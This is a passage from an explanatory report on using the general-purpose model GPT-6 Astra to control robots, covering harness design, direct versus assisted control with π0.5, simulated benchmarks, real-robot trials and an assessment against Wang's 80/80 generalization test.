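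The best-known case is still the arm that painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Huxiu identifies it as an SO-101, which costs about $150, and says Astra watched through a camera both during and between attempts. Williams counts five attempts, one more than the Chinese industry survey reported.

### One turn of the loop

The painting arm looked, moved and looked again. Zhou and colleagues describe the same cycle in much more detail for GPT-GEAR, their harness for Astra. A harness is software that gives a model camera images, tools and a way to send commands to the robot.

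GPT-GEAR has five tools. "Observe" fetches current or earlier images and readings, "Reference" supplies a demonstration if there is one, and "Act" moves the robot. "Status" checks whether the task is complete, and "Finish" ends the attempt.

At each turn t, the model receives an observation:

oₜ = ({Iₜᶜ}, sₜ, {vₜᵐ})

Here Iₜᶜ is the colour image from camera c, and sₜ is the robot's reading of its state, such as its joint angles and gripper position. The last term, vₜᵐ, covers optional inputs such as each camera's position, a map of distances, or touch-sensor readings. For the painting arm, the observation would be a photograph of the paper and brush and the arm's joint angles.

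The extras matter because a flat image does not directly show how far away things are. Zhou and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with ten trials each. Astra succeeded in 47.5 percent of trials with images alone, 60 percent when it also had the cameras' positions and optical settings, and 67.5 percent with a perfect distance map. The rise from 47.5 to 67.5 percent is only eight more successes in 40 trials, and real distance sensors are imperfect. When Astra had to estimate distances itself, it was off by two to four centimetres on average in the three examples they plotted. A first reach will therefore often miss slightly, and the robot depends on the next image to correct it.

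The model then chooses a tool and fills in the settings. It bases the choice on the instruction and on the whole history of the attempt, including earlier images, commands and results. If it chooses to move, it specifies a change in position (Δp), a change in orientation (Δq), a gripper setting between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of small steps the arm may take. The harness adds the changes to the gripper's measured position p and orientation q:

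p(goal) = p(start) + Δp

q(goal) = Δq ⊗ q(start)

Positions add like ordinary numbers. Orientations are quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe a rotation, and the symbol ⊗ combines two rotations into one. Rotations about the same axis add up, but the order matters when the axes differ. Putting Δq on the left means the new rotation is about the fixed axes of the workspace, not the gripper's own axes, which turn with the gripper.

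Suppose the painting arm used this interface and the brush had to move 3 cm right and 4 cm down, and tilt a little further forward. The whole example is invented, including the measured values in the last row.

| | Forward | Left | Up | Forward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 12.0 cm | 0.20 rad |
| Command | 0 | −3.0 cm | −4.0 cm | +0.10 rad |
| Goal | 20.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 8.0 cm | 0.30 rad |
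| Measured afterwards | 20.0 cm | 2.2 cm | 8.1 cm | 0.30 rad |

The extra tilt of 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees) is the quaternion (0.9988, 0, 0.0500, 0). The gripper setting stays the same so that the arm doesn't drop the brush.

The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 cm. GPT-GEAR moves the gripper at most 1 cm and 0.05 radians per step, so the arm needs five steps for the distance and two for the tilt. One command can specify a move of up to 20 cm, but by default it can use only ten steps, so the arm would stop halfway through a 20 cm move and the model would have to send a second command.

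### From a gripper position to joint angles

An arm cannot move its gripper 5 cm except by turning its joints. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that finds the joint angles for a given gripper position and orientation. (Forward kinematics goes the other way, from joint angles to the gripper's position.)

The calculation takes some care because it can have more than one answer, or none. For example, a flat arm with two 15 cm links can reach a point 15 cm forward and 15 cm to the left in two ways. It can point the first link straight ahead and bend the elbow 90 degrees to the left, or point the first link to the left and bend the elbow 90 degrees to the right. It can't reach a point 31 cm away, because it is only 30 cm long when fully stretched.

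The Beijing robot company Galbot uses a standard method called damped least squares for this step (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). The method turns the joints a little at a time towards the goal and penalizes large joint movements, which keeps the arm from lurching when it is almost straight. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with fingertip touch readings added to the images. Neither setup requires a model trained on robot data, so both still count as direct control.

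The controller in GPT-GEAR checks each small step against the robot's joint limits. On a two-armed robot, it cancels the step for both arms if either arm's command is invalid. It doesn't check for collisions along the way, so the model has to predict them. In one real trial, the robot knocked over the shelf it was supposed to rearrange.

After the movement, the harness returns new images and the remaining error, which in the example is about 2 mm. The model can correct the error or carry on. An error of 2 mm can be acceptable for a brushstroke but is often too large for inserting a plug.

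When the model judges the task complete, it calls "Status". In simulation, this tool runs the benchmark's official test of success, and if the test fails, the model carries on. A household robot would not have this advantage, because no software in a kitchen can confirm for certain that the cup is on the shelf. The painting task had no such test either, so Astra had to judge the finished picture from a photograph.

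Sometimes the model also has to move a camera to see what it is doing. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested this on real robots by having Astra put a flower in a vase. On a robot with one arm, the wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera pointed at the vase, and then put the flower in. People who operate robots remotely usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few examples of moving an arm to aim its camera that a VLA could copy.

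### Learning within the conversation

Only Astra's input changed between the first painting and the last, as its earlier attempts and their results were added. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same. Using such input without retraining is called in-context learning. The painting is a simple case, because the model learned from its own mistakes on the same picture.

GPT-GEAR's "Reference" tool supplies outside examples. Without an example, Astra succeeded in 64 percent of trials on five simulated tasks, with ten trials per task. A written description of the steps raised the success rate to 78 percent, and adding video frames and the recorded movements of an arm raised it to 86 percent.

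Video frames on their own made no difference, and showing only the first and last frames lowered success to 46 percent, perhaps because the objects were in different places than in the test. In one task the robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Without an example, Astra kept reaching for the mug from above, and the open door blocked the arm. With recorded movements to adapt, it turned the gripper and got the mug in. The examples came from the same task in a different scene, so this experiment doesn't show that Astra can learn one task from an example of another.

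Huxiu reports that in a less controlled experiment, Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the recording, and the arm then did the task on the first try. The result seems to favour video, but one success without a comparison does not show that the video helped, since Astra might have succeeded without it.

### Direct and assisted control

In direct control, the general-purpose model specifies every movement of the gripper. In assisted control, it reviews or corrects movements that a VLA or another learned controller proposes. The Galbot Team compared the two in simulation. The assisted version used π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence.

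Under direct control, Astra set the gripper's targets for one to five control steps, at most a fifth of a second of movement, before taking a new observation. Under assisted control, π0.5 first proposed 50 steps, which the harness converted from joint angles into gripper positions so that Astra could evaluate them. Astra then either had the robot execute the first one to fifteen steps or replaced them with a short correction of its own.

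The first comparison used ten tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, with five trials per task. Both versions started from identical scenes. Direct control succeeded in 13 of 50 trials and assisted control in 24. In the assisted trials, π0.5 generated 86 percent of the steps the robot carried out. Galbot deliberately chose many tasks on which π0.5 had done badly. Adjusted to the same mix of tasks, π0.5's published success rate is about 16 percent.

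The second comparison used ten RoboLab tasks in which a single arm mostly picks things up and puts them down. Direct control now succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and assisted control in 46.

| | Direct | Assisted | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: all ten tasks | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 | about 16% (published, adjusted) |
| RoboDojo: putting bottles in a bin | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |
| RoboDojo: folding clothes | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |
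| RoboDojo: building a tower | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |
| RoboDojo: sorting objects by type | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |
| RoboLab: all ten tasks | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Galbot attributes the reversal to how well the VLA's learned movements suit the task. The version of π0.5 used on RoboDojo was trained on that benchmark's tasks. It supplied two-arm movements, which Astra has difficulty composing one position at a time, and Astra could correct the target when π0.5 chose the wrong one. On RoboLab, π0.5 had not been trained on the tasks and succeeded in only 36 percent of trials on its own. Astra could already do the simple movements, so π0.5's poor proposals added errors for it to correct.

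The results for individual tasks fit this account. Assistance helped most with folding, stacking and other work that needs coordinated movement, and it did harm when the robot had to sort objects, where the hard part is knowing what goes where. But the two benchmarks differ in several ways, including the number of arms, the difficulty of the tasks and π0.5's training. The evidence for the reversal is also weak. If both methods were equally good on RoboLab, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about a third of the time. Galbot also allowed Astra repeat attempts there, and allowed more decisions in two of the direct trials. It is safer to conclude that the VLA did not help on RoboLab than that it did harm.

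A third experiment by Galbot is a fairer test of the explanation because it uses a single benchmark. In simulated kitchens, a wheeled robot attempted ten tasks of kinds that π0.5 had trained on and five that combined steps in ways it hadn't. On the familiar tasks, assisted control succeeded in 20 of 50 trials and direct control in 11. On the unfamiliar ones, direct control succeeded in 14 of 25 trials, assisted control in 9, and π0.5 alone in one. There were few trials, and the harnesses also differed in how they handled earlier images, but the reversal between assisted and direct control is consistent with Galbot's explanation. The result matters for Wang's 80/80 test because the test requires success in unfamiliar places, where a VLA's training is least likely to apply.

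Whether Astra helps also depends on when it takes control. In one of Galbot's trials, two robot hands had to stack disks on a peg, and π0.5 proposed releasing a disk too early. Astra detected that the disk was still above its support, lowered it in small corrections and then returned control to π0.5 for the release. In another trial, Astra's corrections moved the disk away from the peg, and the robot recovered only when π0.5 took over again.

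### The same model in different harnesses

The joint research team also compared seven arrangements on RoboDojo, again with a version of π0.5 trained on the benchmark. The success rates are averages over RoboDojo's task categories.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% |
| Astra controls the gripper directly | 15.56% |
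| Astra reviews π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.61% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.83% |
| Direct control with in-context learning | 29.67% |
| Review combined with in-context learning | 54.17% |

In the worst arrangement, which most resembles SayCan, Astra gave π0.5 its next instruction but could not change the movements before the robot made them. The result was no better than π0.5 alone, which suggests that planning was not the main obstacle. The success rate rose more than fourfold once Astra could accept, change or reject each proposed movement.

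Tasks that require memory, such as counting or finding a hidden object, provide similar evidence. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra controlled the gripper directly and succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated trials, or 92.1 percent. A different team's system, which used Astra only as a planner, reached 79.1 percent. The two systems also differ in their training and software, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to direct control.

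In-context learning had the largest effect in the joint team's comparison. Before the tests, Astra used the benchmark's training demonstrations to write itself a package of material for each task. Each package contained instructions, reference images, recorded movements, small programs (some for inverse kinematics), and advice on recovering from mistakes. The team then froze the packages so that nothing from one test could help with the next.

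Adding this package to direct control raised success by 14 percentage points, and adding review by π0.5 raised it by 10. Adding both raised it by almost 39. The package probably helps Astra recognize bad proposals, and π0.5 probably supplies movements that Astra can't easily compose, but the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The combination used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) as the best arrangement without a package.

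The 54 percent therefore depends on recordings of robots doing the same tasks, even though nobody retrained Astra. Wang's phrase "zero training" could also describe this arrangement, so the phrase is not very informative unless he explains what was in the prompt. Someone who buys a robot for a new home will not have a set of demonstrations for it. In the joint team's tests, the success rate was lowest in the group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

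The same model thus scored from about 6 to 54 percent on the same benchmark, depending on the software around it. Wang said in Hangzhou that the central challenge was fitting the model's inputs and outputs to real robots, and these results support him. They also mean that robots could improve considerably before GPT-7 arrives if engineers build better harnesses for existing models.

### Gripper positions and joint angles

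The joint team also had Astra set the joint angles directly, without inverse kinematics. Its success rate fell to 9.72 percent, from 15.56 percent when it gave gripper positions. When it gave a direction and a distance, such as a few centimetres to the left, the rate was 18.06 percent, slightly higher than with gripper positions.

The team suspects a mismatch between how the model represents a scene and the numbers needed to control a joint. An image shows that the brush is a centimetre too low, but not which joints should turn, which depends on the arm's posture. With the flat arm from the earlier example, moving the gripper 1 cm forward takes a turn of about 4 degrees at the elbow alone in the first posture, and about 4 degrees at both joints, in opposite directions, in the second. A model that commands gripper positions can write "1 cm forward" in either case, and conventional software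 calculates the joint turns exactly.

Gripper positions also carry over better than joint angles from one robot to another. Two arms with different links need different joint angles to reach the same cup, but their grippers move to the same position.

Success also depends on how many movements the model commits to at once. When the team made Astra give four gripper positions per decision, success fell to 11.39 percent, because the robot carried out all four before the model could check whether the first had worked. Letting Astra choose between one and four raised success to 20 percent. Movements near an object need more checking than long movements through empty air.

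### Keeping a humanoid upright while the model thinks

A slow model can still control an arm bolted to a table. If Astra takes ten seconds to choose the next brushstroke, the brush stays where it is. But a humanoid has to adjust its joints constantly to avoid falling, and no current general-purpose model responds quickly enough to do that.

Engineers solve this with layers that run at different speeds. In Galbot's simulated humanoid trials, Astra chose a walking speed and a rate of turn, or gave positions for the pelvis and wrists. A whole-body controller, a smaller model that had already learned to balance and walk, turned these into coordinated movement and updated it 50 times a second. Below it, a simple control rule ran at each joint 500 times a second:

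torque = kₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The first part pulls the joint towards its target, with more force the further away it is. The second part slows the joint so it doesn't swing past the target. The constants kₚ and k_d set the strength of each part. If these layers ran on a real robot while Astra spent ten seconds computing, the whole-body controller would update the movement 500 times and each joint would correct itself 5,000 times.

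Galbot classes this as assisted control because Astra drives the motors through a trained controller. The same is probably true of demonstrations in which GPT-6 "controls" a humanoid. If Unitree's painting robot was a humanoid, software of this kind almost certainly kept it upright.

The fast layers keep the robot upright, but they don't determine where it goes. A robot walking at half a metre per second covers five metres in ten seconds, so a slow model has to command short movements with a definite stop. The robot also doesn't follow commands exactly. In one of Galbot's tests, a command to walk at 1.25 metres per second produced a speed of about 1.48, and only new observations could reveal the difference.

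Attempts to have Astra control more of a robot's movement went badly. Huxiu describes a test in which Astra set the joint targets of a simulated Go1, one of Unitree's four-legged robots, 50 times a second. The simulation had to stop during every call to the model, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. Galbot had Astra describe a humanoid's whole movement, which took 1,625 numbers for every half second, and a trained controller then tried to follow it. The robot fell on the first attempt and hardly advanced on the next three. On the fifth, it stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. A model built to generate such movements got the same robot to the goal in 13 seconds.

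In tests on a real Unitree G1, the joint research team left balance and walking to existing controllers. Astra used Unitree's speed controls to turn the robot and walk it to a target, and succeeded in all three attempts. In a separate task, it set the angles of the arm joints and opened and closed the hands to pick up an object and drop it, and succeeded in two out of three attempts. The arrangement can work on a physical humanoid, but six attempts are too few to show how reliably, and neither task required the robot to both walk somewhere and pick something up.

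## How well it works on unfamiliar tasks, rooms and robots

A robot passes Wang's 80/80 test only if it can work in places it has never seen, and he puts generalization first among the things still needed for large-scale use. In experiments since September 2026, GPT-6 Astra has succeeded nearly every time in some tests and never in others. The results depend mostly on how closely the test resembles examples the model has learned from and on whether the robot is real or simulated.

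### Twelve simulated benchmarks

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the broadest of these experiments. The joint research team ran Astra on 12 benchmarks covering tabletop robot arms, hands with fingers, a humanoid, a wheeled household robot and navigation through buildings. The team wanted to find the most Astra could do, so it helped the model in two ways.

Before the tests, Astra studied the recordings of successful runs that most benchmarks supply, and wrote itself the same kind of package as in the team's harness comparison. It had ten recordings per task on most of RoboDojo and about 100 per task on SIMPLE, in which a simulated Unitree G1 picks things up and hands them over. The team also let Astra take up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. An attempt that used up the usual number generally continued in the same scene, and anything the robot had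 knocked over stayed where it was.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Astra, normal steps | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | several tabletop skills in a row | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-PRO | tabletop tasks in altered scenes | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | longer chains of tabletop skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
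| SIMPLE | humanoid picks up and hands over objects | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| VLN-CE RxR | follows directions through a building | 76.5% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| VLN-CE R2R | follows directions through a building | 81.3% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| DexJoCo | handles tools with fingered hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboDojo | varied work with two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab | tabletop tasks without demonstrations | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
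| Bench2Dex | two-handed work with fingered hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR | long household jobs | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tested |
| LHPR-VLN | finds several places in a fixed order | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

The earlier systems were limited to the normal number of steps, so the fair comparison is with Astra's scores under the same limit. Astra matched or beat the best earlier result on ten of the 12 benchmarks. On two of them (LIBERO-PRO and R2R), that earlier result also came from Astra, running in someone else's harness. The RoboDojo figures are for direct control with the package.

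On SIMPLE, the team tested demonstrations and extra steps separately and together. In the 80 trials with complete results, Astra succeeded in 65 with neither, 77 with demonstrations alone, 79 with extra steps alone and 79 with both. Extra steps therefore fully made up for the lack of demonstrations. But these trials came from three fairly easy tasks, on which two models trained on robot data managed 74. In a larger set of 120 trials at the normal step limit, demonstrations raised Astra's successes from 85 to 109. Even with demonstrations, success fell from 39 of 40 to 31 of 40 when the team also moved the target object. In August, Wang described the same weakness in conventional models, but with a larger drop.

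Allowing extra steps had the largest effect on RoboDojo, where the success rate roughly tripled. On precision tasks, such as inserting a key, it rose from 15 to 87.5 percent. The team attributes this to Astra's ability to notice that a movement has failed and try another way. The normal step limit had often stopped the robot while it was recovering.

Extra steps helped much less on long tasks. On LHPR-VLN, which requires the robot to find two to four places in order, they added only nine completed routes out of 114. Astra reached 63 percent of the individual places but completed just 29 percent of the routes. Most of that gap arises because the robot must find every place on a route to complete it, and a robot with a 63 percent chance of finding each place will find three in a row only 25 percent of the time. The team had made the benchmark easier by leaving out 91 routes where a target was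 not visible from the reference path.

Astra had demonstrations of all 100 household tasks it attempted on the BEHAVIOR benchmark. It tried each task once and completed 37. When it had to set joint angles instead of gripper positions, it completed one.

### Why the high scores are an upper bound

A score near 100 percent on LIBERO or SIMPLE means Astra can do a known task on a known robot after studying recordings of the relevant movements. The SIMPLE tests changed the table's texture, the lighting, the clutter and the object's position, but not the task. LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long were somewhat harder in this respect, because the recordings showed single skills and Astra had to combine them in different orders. But on those two benchmarks, the software gave Astra the objects' locations, which a household robot has to work out from its cameras.

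The extra steps effectively allow many retries, and Wang's test has no rule about retries. Retrying has no penalty in simulation, where the clock stops while the model computes, no motor overheats, and the gripper can hit the table repeatedly without damage. In the navigation tests, the team allowed the extra steps only on routes that had failed and kept every earlier success, so the score could not go down.

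Benchmarks can also count a result as a success when a person would not accept it. In one of BEHAVIOR's tasks, bacon still counts as cooked after it has burned, and the robot does not have to turn off the stove. The joint team treats its own scores as a limit on what Astra can do under favourable conditions. It argues that future benchmarks should not provide demonstrations of the tasks and should keep the simulated world running while the model is computing.

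### Tasks without matching demonstrations

Two of the benchmarks include tasks for which Astra had no recordings. RoboDojo has eight, called "Open", for which the team gave Astra a general package based on 340 recordings of other tasks. Astra's success rate on these eight was 15 percent within the normal step limit and 67.5 percent with extra steps.

With extra steps, Astra succeeded in all five trials on each of five tasks, including stacking and sorting blocks as instructed, but in only two of 15 trials on the other three tasks. It once picked an object shown in a picture off a moving conveyor, once poured as instructed, and never got all the tools into a toolbox. Because it failed only on certain tasks, an owner could at least learn which jobs not to give such a robot.

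Recordings of other tasks may even have done harm. In a separate comparison at the normal limit, Astra succeeded in 7 of 24 trials on the Open tasks without a package and in 6 of 40 with the general package. There were few trials and the two harnesses differed, so the safest reading is that the package did not help. When Astra had the package and also reviewed movements proposed by the vision-language-action model π0.5, it succeeded in 16 of 24 trials. A lack of matching demonstrations therefore does not always prevent success, though that version of π0.5 had trained on RoboDojo's other tasks.

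RoboLab provides no training recordings for any of its 120 tasks. Astra scored 57 percent within the normal step limit, about twice π0.5's 28 percent. Its score of 69 percent with extra steps is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can do unfamiliar tabletop tasks. Galbot scored higher on the same benchmark, with 49 successes in 50 trials, but probably mainly because it chose ten mostly simple tasks. The choice of tasks for Wang's test could change the result by a similar amount.

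The joint team also built a simulated one-bedroom apartment and, without giving Astra any demonstrations, put it in control of an AgiBot G2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The instructions described what a resident needed, such as breakfast before leaving for work. While tidying a desk, the robot moved a book and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. It opened the refrigerator to store milk and left the door open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit. It tried to close an unfamiliar tap by pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed.

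In another attempt, the robot held the refrigerator open with one arm but could not reach the bacon with the other, because the door was in the way. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. A person would step to one side, but Astra planned for the gripper and the handle but not for where its body had to stand. The team selected these episodes to illustrate failures, so the episodes don't show how often Astra fails. They do show problems that demonstrations can hide, because a recording of someone opening that refrigerator also shows where to stand. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot.

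### Eight real robots

The joint team then connected Astra to eight real robots and gave it no demonstrations. A person wrote down what a technician would normally know when installing a robot, such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and for some robots added advice on where to grip. Most trials were limited to about an hour, and a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

| Robot | Task | Successes |
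|---|---|---|
| Franka 3, one arm | stack blocks in a box | 6 of 6 |
| | fold a garment | 2 of 4 |
| | insert a plug | 0 of 3 |
| Franka Panda, one arm | stack rolls of tape | 3 of 3 |
| | fold a towel or cloth | 3 of 4 |
| | insert a plug | 0 of 5 |
| AgileX PiPER, one arm | nest containers in a bowl | 3 of 3 |
| | fold clothes | 3 of 3 |
| | insert a plug | 0 of 3 |
| Tianji M6S, two fingered hands | grasp a toy with a script written by a person | 3 of 3 |
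| | grasp a toy with code written by Astra | 0 of 3 |
| | grasp a bottle with a script written by a person | 1 of 3 |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, wheels and two arms | find a washing machine and press a button | 2 of 2 |
| | put flowers in a basket | 0 of 2 |
| AgileX Tracer, wheels and one arm | find the way or search for something | 9 of 23 |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | pick up a toy and drop it on the table | 2 of 3 |
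| | turn, walk to a table and stop | 3 of 3 |

The team reports 17 successes in 18 trials of the simplest work, picking up rigid objects and putting them down. This is a strong result for a model that had no training on any of these robots. However, the total probably includes the three toy grasps for which a person had written a script, and Astra failed each time it had to write the grasping code itself.

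The folding results are hard to compare because each operator decided what counted as folded. On the PiPER, a smaller, layered packet of cloth counted, even with wrinkles and uneven edges.

The plug task, which Astra failed in all 11 attempts, differs most from the simulated results. In RoboDojo, Astra completed a similar task, plugging in a charger, in all five trials when given demonstrations and extra steps. The results differ mainly because of contact and precision, but they also show that a high benchmark score in simulation may not predict success on a real robot.

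The longer jobs had mixed results even when they counted as successes. The Galaxea robot found the washing machine and pressed the "Warm" button both times, but the wash did not start, partly because "Start" has to be pressed soon afterwards. In the flower task, the robot moved one of eight flowers over two attempts before its torso overheated.

The G1's trials were also easier than their descriptions suggest. The team locked the robot's legs and waist while it handled the toy, so when the toy fell off the table in the failed trial, the robot could not bend down or step across to retrieve it. When it walked to the table, it was told to stop about ten centimetres away. Because it was also told not to touch the table, it stopped 15 to 20 centimetres away by its own estimate, which human testers might accept.

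The team also reports that a pair of PiPER arms succeeded in all 14 runs, which included folding a T-shirt and putting flowers in a vase, and that the Galaxea robot succeeded in all nine runs of tabletop tasks. The team presents the 14 runs as demonstrations of what Astra can do, and the nine also come from a selection of reported runs. These results show that the tasks are possible, but not how often the robots succeed at them.

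### Unfamiliar robots

Wang's test covers tasks and places, but does not require a model to work on more than one kind of robot. A company like Unitree would still benefit from a model that can control new machines, because each new product would need less work. The eight-robot trials are encouraging because Astra controlled single arms, fingered hands, wheeled bases and a humanoid without any change to its weights. On the Galaxea robot, Astra wrote its own description of the machine from the manufacturer's documents and sensor and controller readings, without moving the robot.

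A robot can do much better when its software knows more about its body. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that keeps an explicit description of how the robot's parts move and what effect they have. The description starts from one recording of the robot doing something unrelated to the task, which is much easier to get than a demonstration of every chore. The software then corrects the description as evidence comes in. In 32 trials on four real-robot tasks, the robot completed 75 percent with this description and 25 percent with an ordinary harness.

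Videos of people can also replace robot demonstrations. In *ATLAS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 directs a real G1 using one video of a person doing the task and one written instruction. In one task, the robot walks to a sofa, picks up a piece of rubbish on the way and puts it in a bin. Wang He of Galbot added the condition that ordinary people should be able to teach the robot. This method would come close to meeting it, because filming a chore takes a minute and needs no technical skill. The method would not satisfy Wang Xingxing's test if the owner had to make a new video for every task.

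### Finding the way in unfamiliar buildings

Navigation comes closest to meeting the second half of the 80/80 test. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot reports that Astra followed written directions through simulated buildings to the correct destination in 92 percent of 50 trials on the RxR benchmark. It also found objects in 82 percent of 50 trials in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. Astra succeeded more often and took more efficient routes than the other navigation models Galbot tested, although its searches involved substantial detours.

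The joint team's results on RxR are similar, at 82 percent with the normal number of steps and 90 percent with extra steps. The team prepared Astra only with buildings that did not appear in the test, so the results are evidence that it can generalize to new places. But a trial counts as successful if the robot stops within three metres of its goal. That may be close enough for finding the kitchen, but a robot that has to take a cup from a shelf needs to stop within reach of it.

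On the real Tracer robot, Astra succeeded in nine of 23 trials. It reached a monitor in three and never found a vacuum cleaner. Sometimes it forgot that it had already arrived, and after a collision it almost never planned a way out. The equipment contributed to these failures. The robot had one uncalibrated camera, no map and no way to detect collisions, and it estimated its position only from the speeds it was told to drive at.

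Better equipment seems to help. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a G1 carried a laser scanner, and Astra only had to point to a destination on an overhead map. Conventional software then calculated a collision-free path. In a single demonstration, the robot walked from a corridor to a bed and then to a fruit and vegetable area. It had to remember where the bed was, and it returned there after the researchers had switched off some of the lights.

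### A simulated humanoid in new rooms

AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark released on November 25, 2026, tests manual tasks in new rooms. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes language models controlling a simulated G1 in ten household and light industrial tasks. A model first practises each task in five different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten further scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Task details also change, such as which melody the robot has to play or which shelf it has to use.

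GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model reached its goal in every navigation trial.

The models did much worse at the household chores. In 90 attempts between them to put a dish in the dishwasher, they got only five into the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, even after five practice runs, which had been enough for Astra to learn the piano.

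As with RoboDojo's Open tasks, success is uneven. Astra had 40 of its 61 successes on navigation and the three tasks it completed every time. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts on the other six tasks, which include many of the chores people want a robot for, as well as carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

Artificial Analysis also gives Astra a score of 71 out of 100. This score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 80 percent in Wang's test. The comparable figure is 61, but even that was measured with practice allowed on each task, which the stricter version of Wang's test rules out.

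### Real kitchens and rented homes

*HomeBody* (Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real G1 in a kitchen it had not seen before. The researchers, from Stanford and Caltech, did not train the system on that kitchen or train a new robot model for the trial. Astra chose from a library of existing skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The software reported back whether each skill had worked, and stored images from around the room so that the robot could return to things no longer in view.

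In one task, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the cartons of milk and orange juice that had gone bad. The robot put the bags on the kitchen island and discarded the cartons over several trips. In the other, the person had forgotten some medicine and asked the robot to get it, without saying where it was. Astra used its stored images to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw out a carton.

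These requests are close to what Wang describes because the place was unfamiliar, the instructions were in ordinary language, and the robot had to both walk and use its hands. But two filmed tasks in one kitchen do not establish how often the robot succeeds. 钟宸 (2026), in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了*, points out that the video of the medicine task is heavily sped up, the cleaning took a long time, and the robot did not rummage through things as people often do when they tidy. The approach is also limited by its library of skills. If the library has no skill for opening a certain kind of door or lid, Astra can recognize it but cannot open it.

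The American robot company Figure ran the trial with the most homes. On September 17, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco area and had its humanoid do tasks there without new training. Adcock (2026) attributes this to Helix 2.5, a neural network that Figure built for its own robots, not a general-purpose model. He posted four hours of video, or about eight minutes per home if divided evenly.

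Figure's announcement is relevant because Wang didn't specify what kind of model must pass his test. If a robot-trained model passed it first, he would still be right about the date, though wrong about GPT-7. The 30 homes match the test's unfamiliar settings better than any trial of Astra does, but Adcock's posts contain no success rate, and Figure chose both the homes and the tasks.

### Against the 80/80 test

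Each of these experiments covers part of the test, but none gives a robot the same list of tasks in many unfamiliar places and counts the places where it passes.

| Result | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with demonstrations | whether Astra can do a wide range of known tasks | new tasks, the cost of failure and, except in navigation, new places |
| RoboDojo Open and RoboLab | tasks without matching demonstrations | how success varies from home to home |
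| Eight real robots | real objects, without demonstrations | the same tasks in many places |
| Galbot's navigation trials | finding the way in unfamiliar buildings | any work with the hands |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | ten tasks in new rooms | tasks without practice, and real hardware |
| HomeBody | ordinary requests in a real, unfamiliar kitchen | more than two tasks, and a success rate |
| Figure's 30 homes | many real, unfamiliar homes | a success rate, and general-purpose models |

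AA-Robotics-Sim is the closest in form to the test, and its results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra attempted all ten tasks in each new home and had to complete eight. It always fails at the laundry and nearly always at the dishwasher, so it would need to succeed at all eight others. It does four of those reliably. On the other four (chess, the box, pouring coffee and watering plants), it succeeded in at most 21 of 40 attempts. If those results are independent, it would complete all four in at most about 8 percent of homes, while the test requires 80 percent.

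Removing the two worst chores from the list would not be enough, because Astra would still reach 80 percent in only about a third of homes, assuming the same success rates. It would have to complete seven of the eight remaining tasks, including at least three of the four uncertain ones.

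## Contact, precision and the last few centimetres

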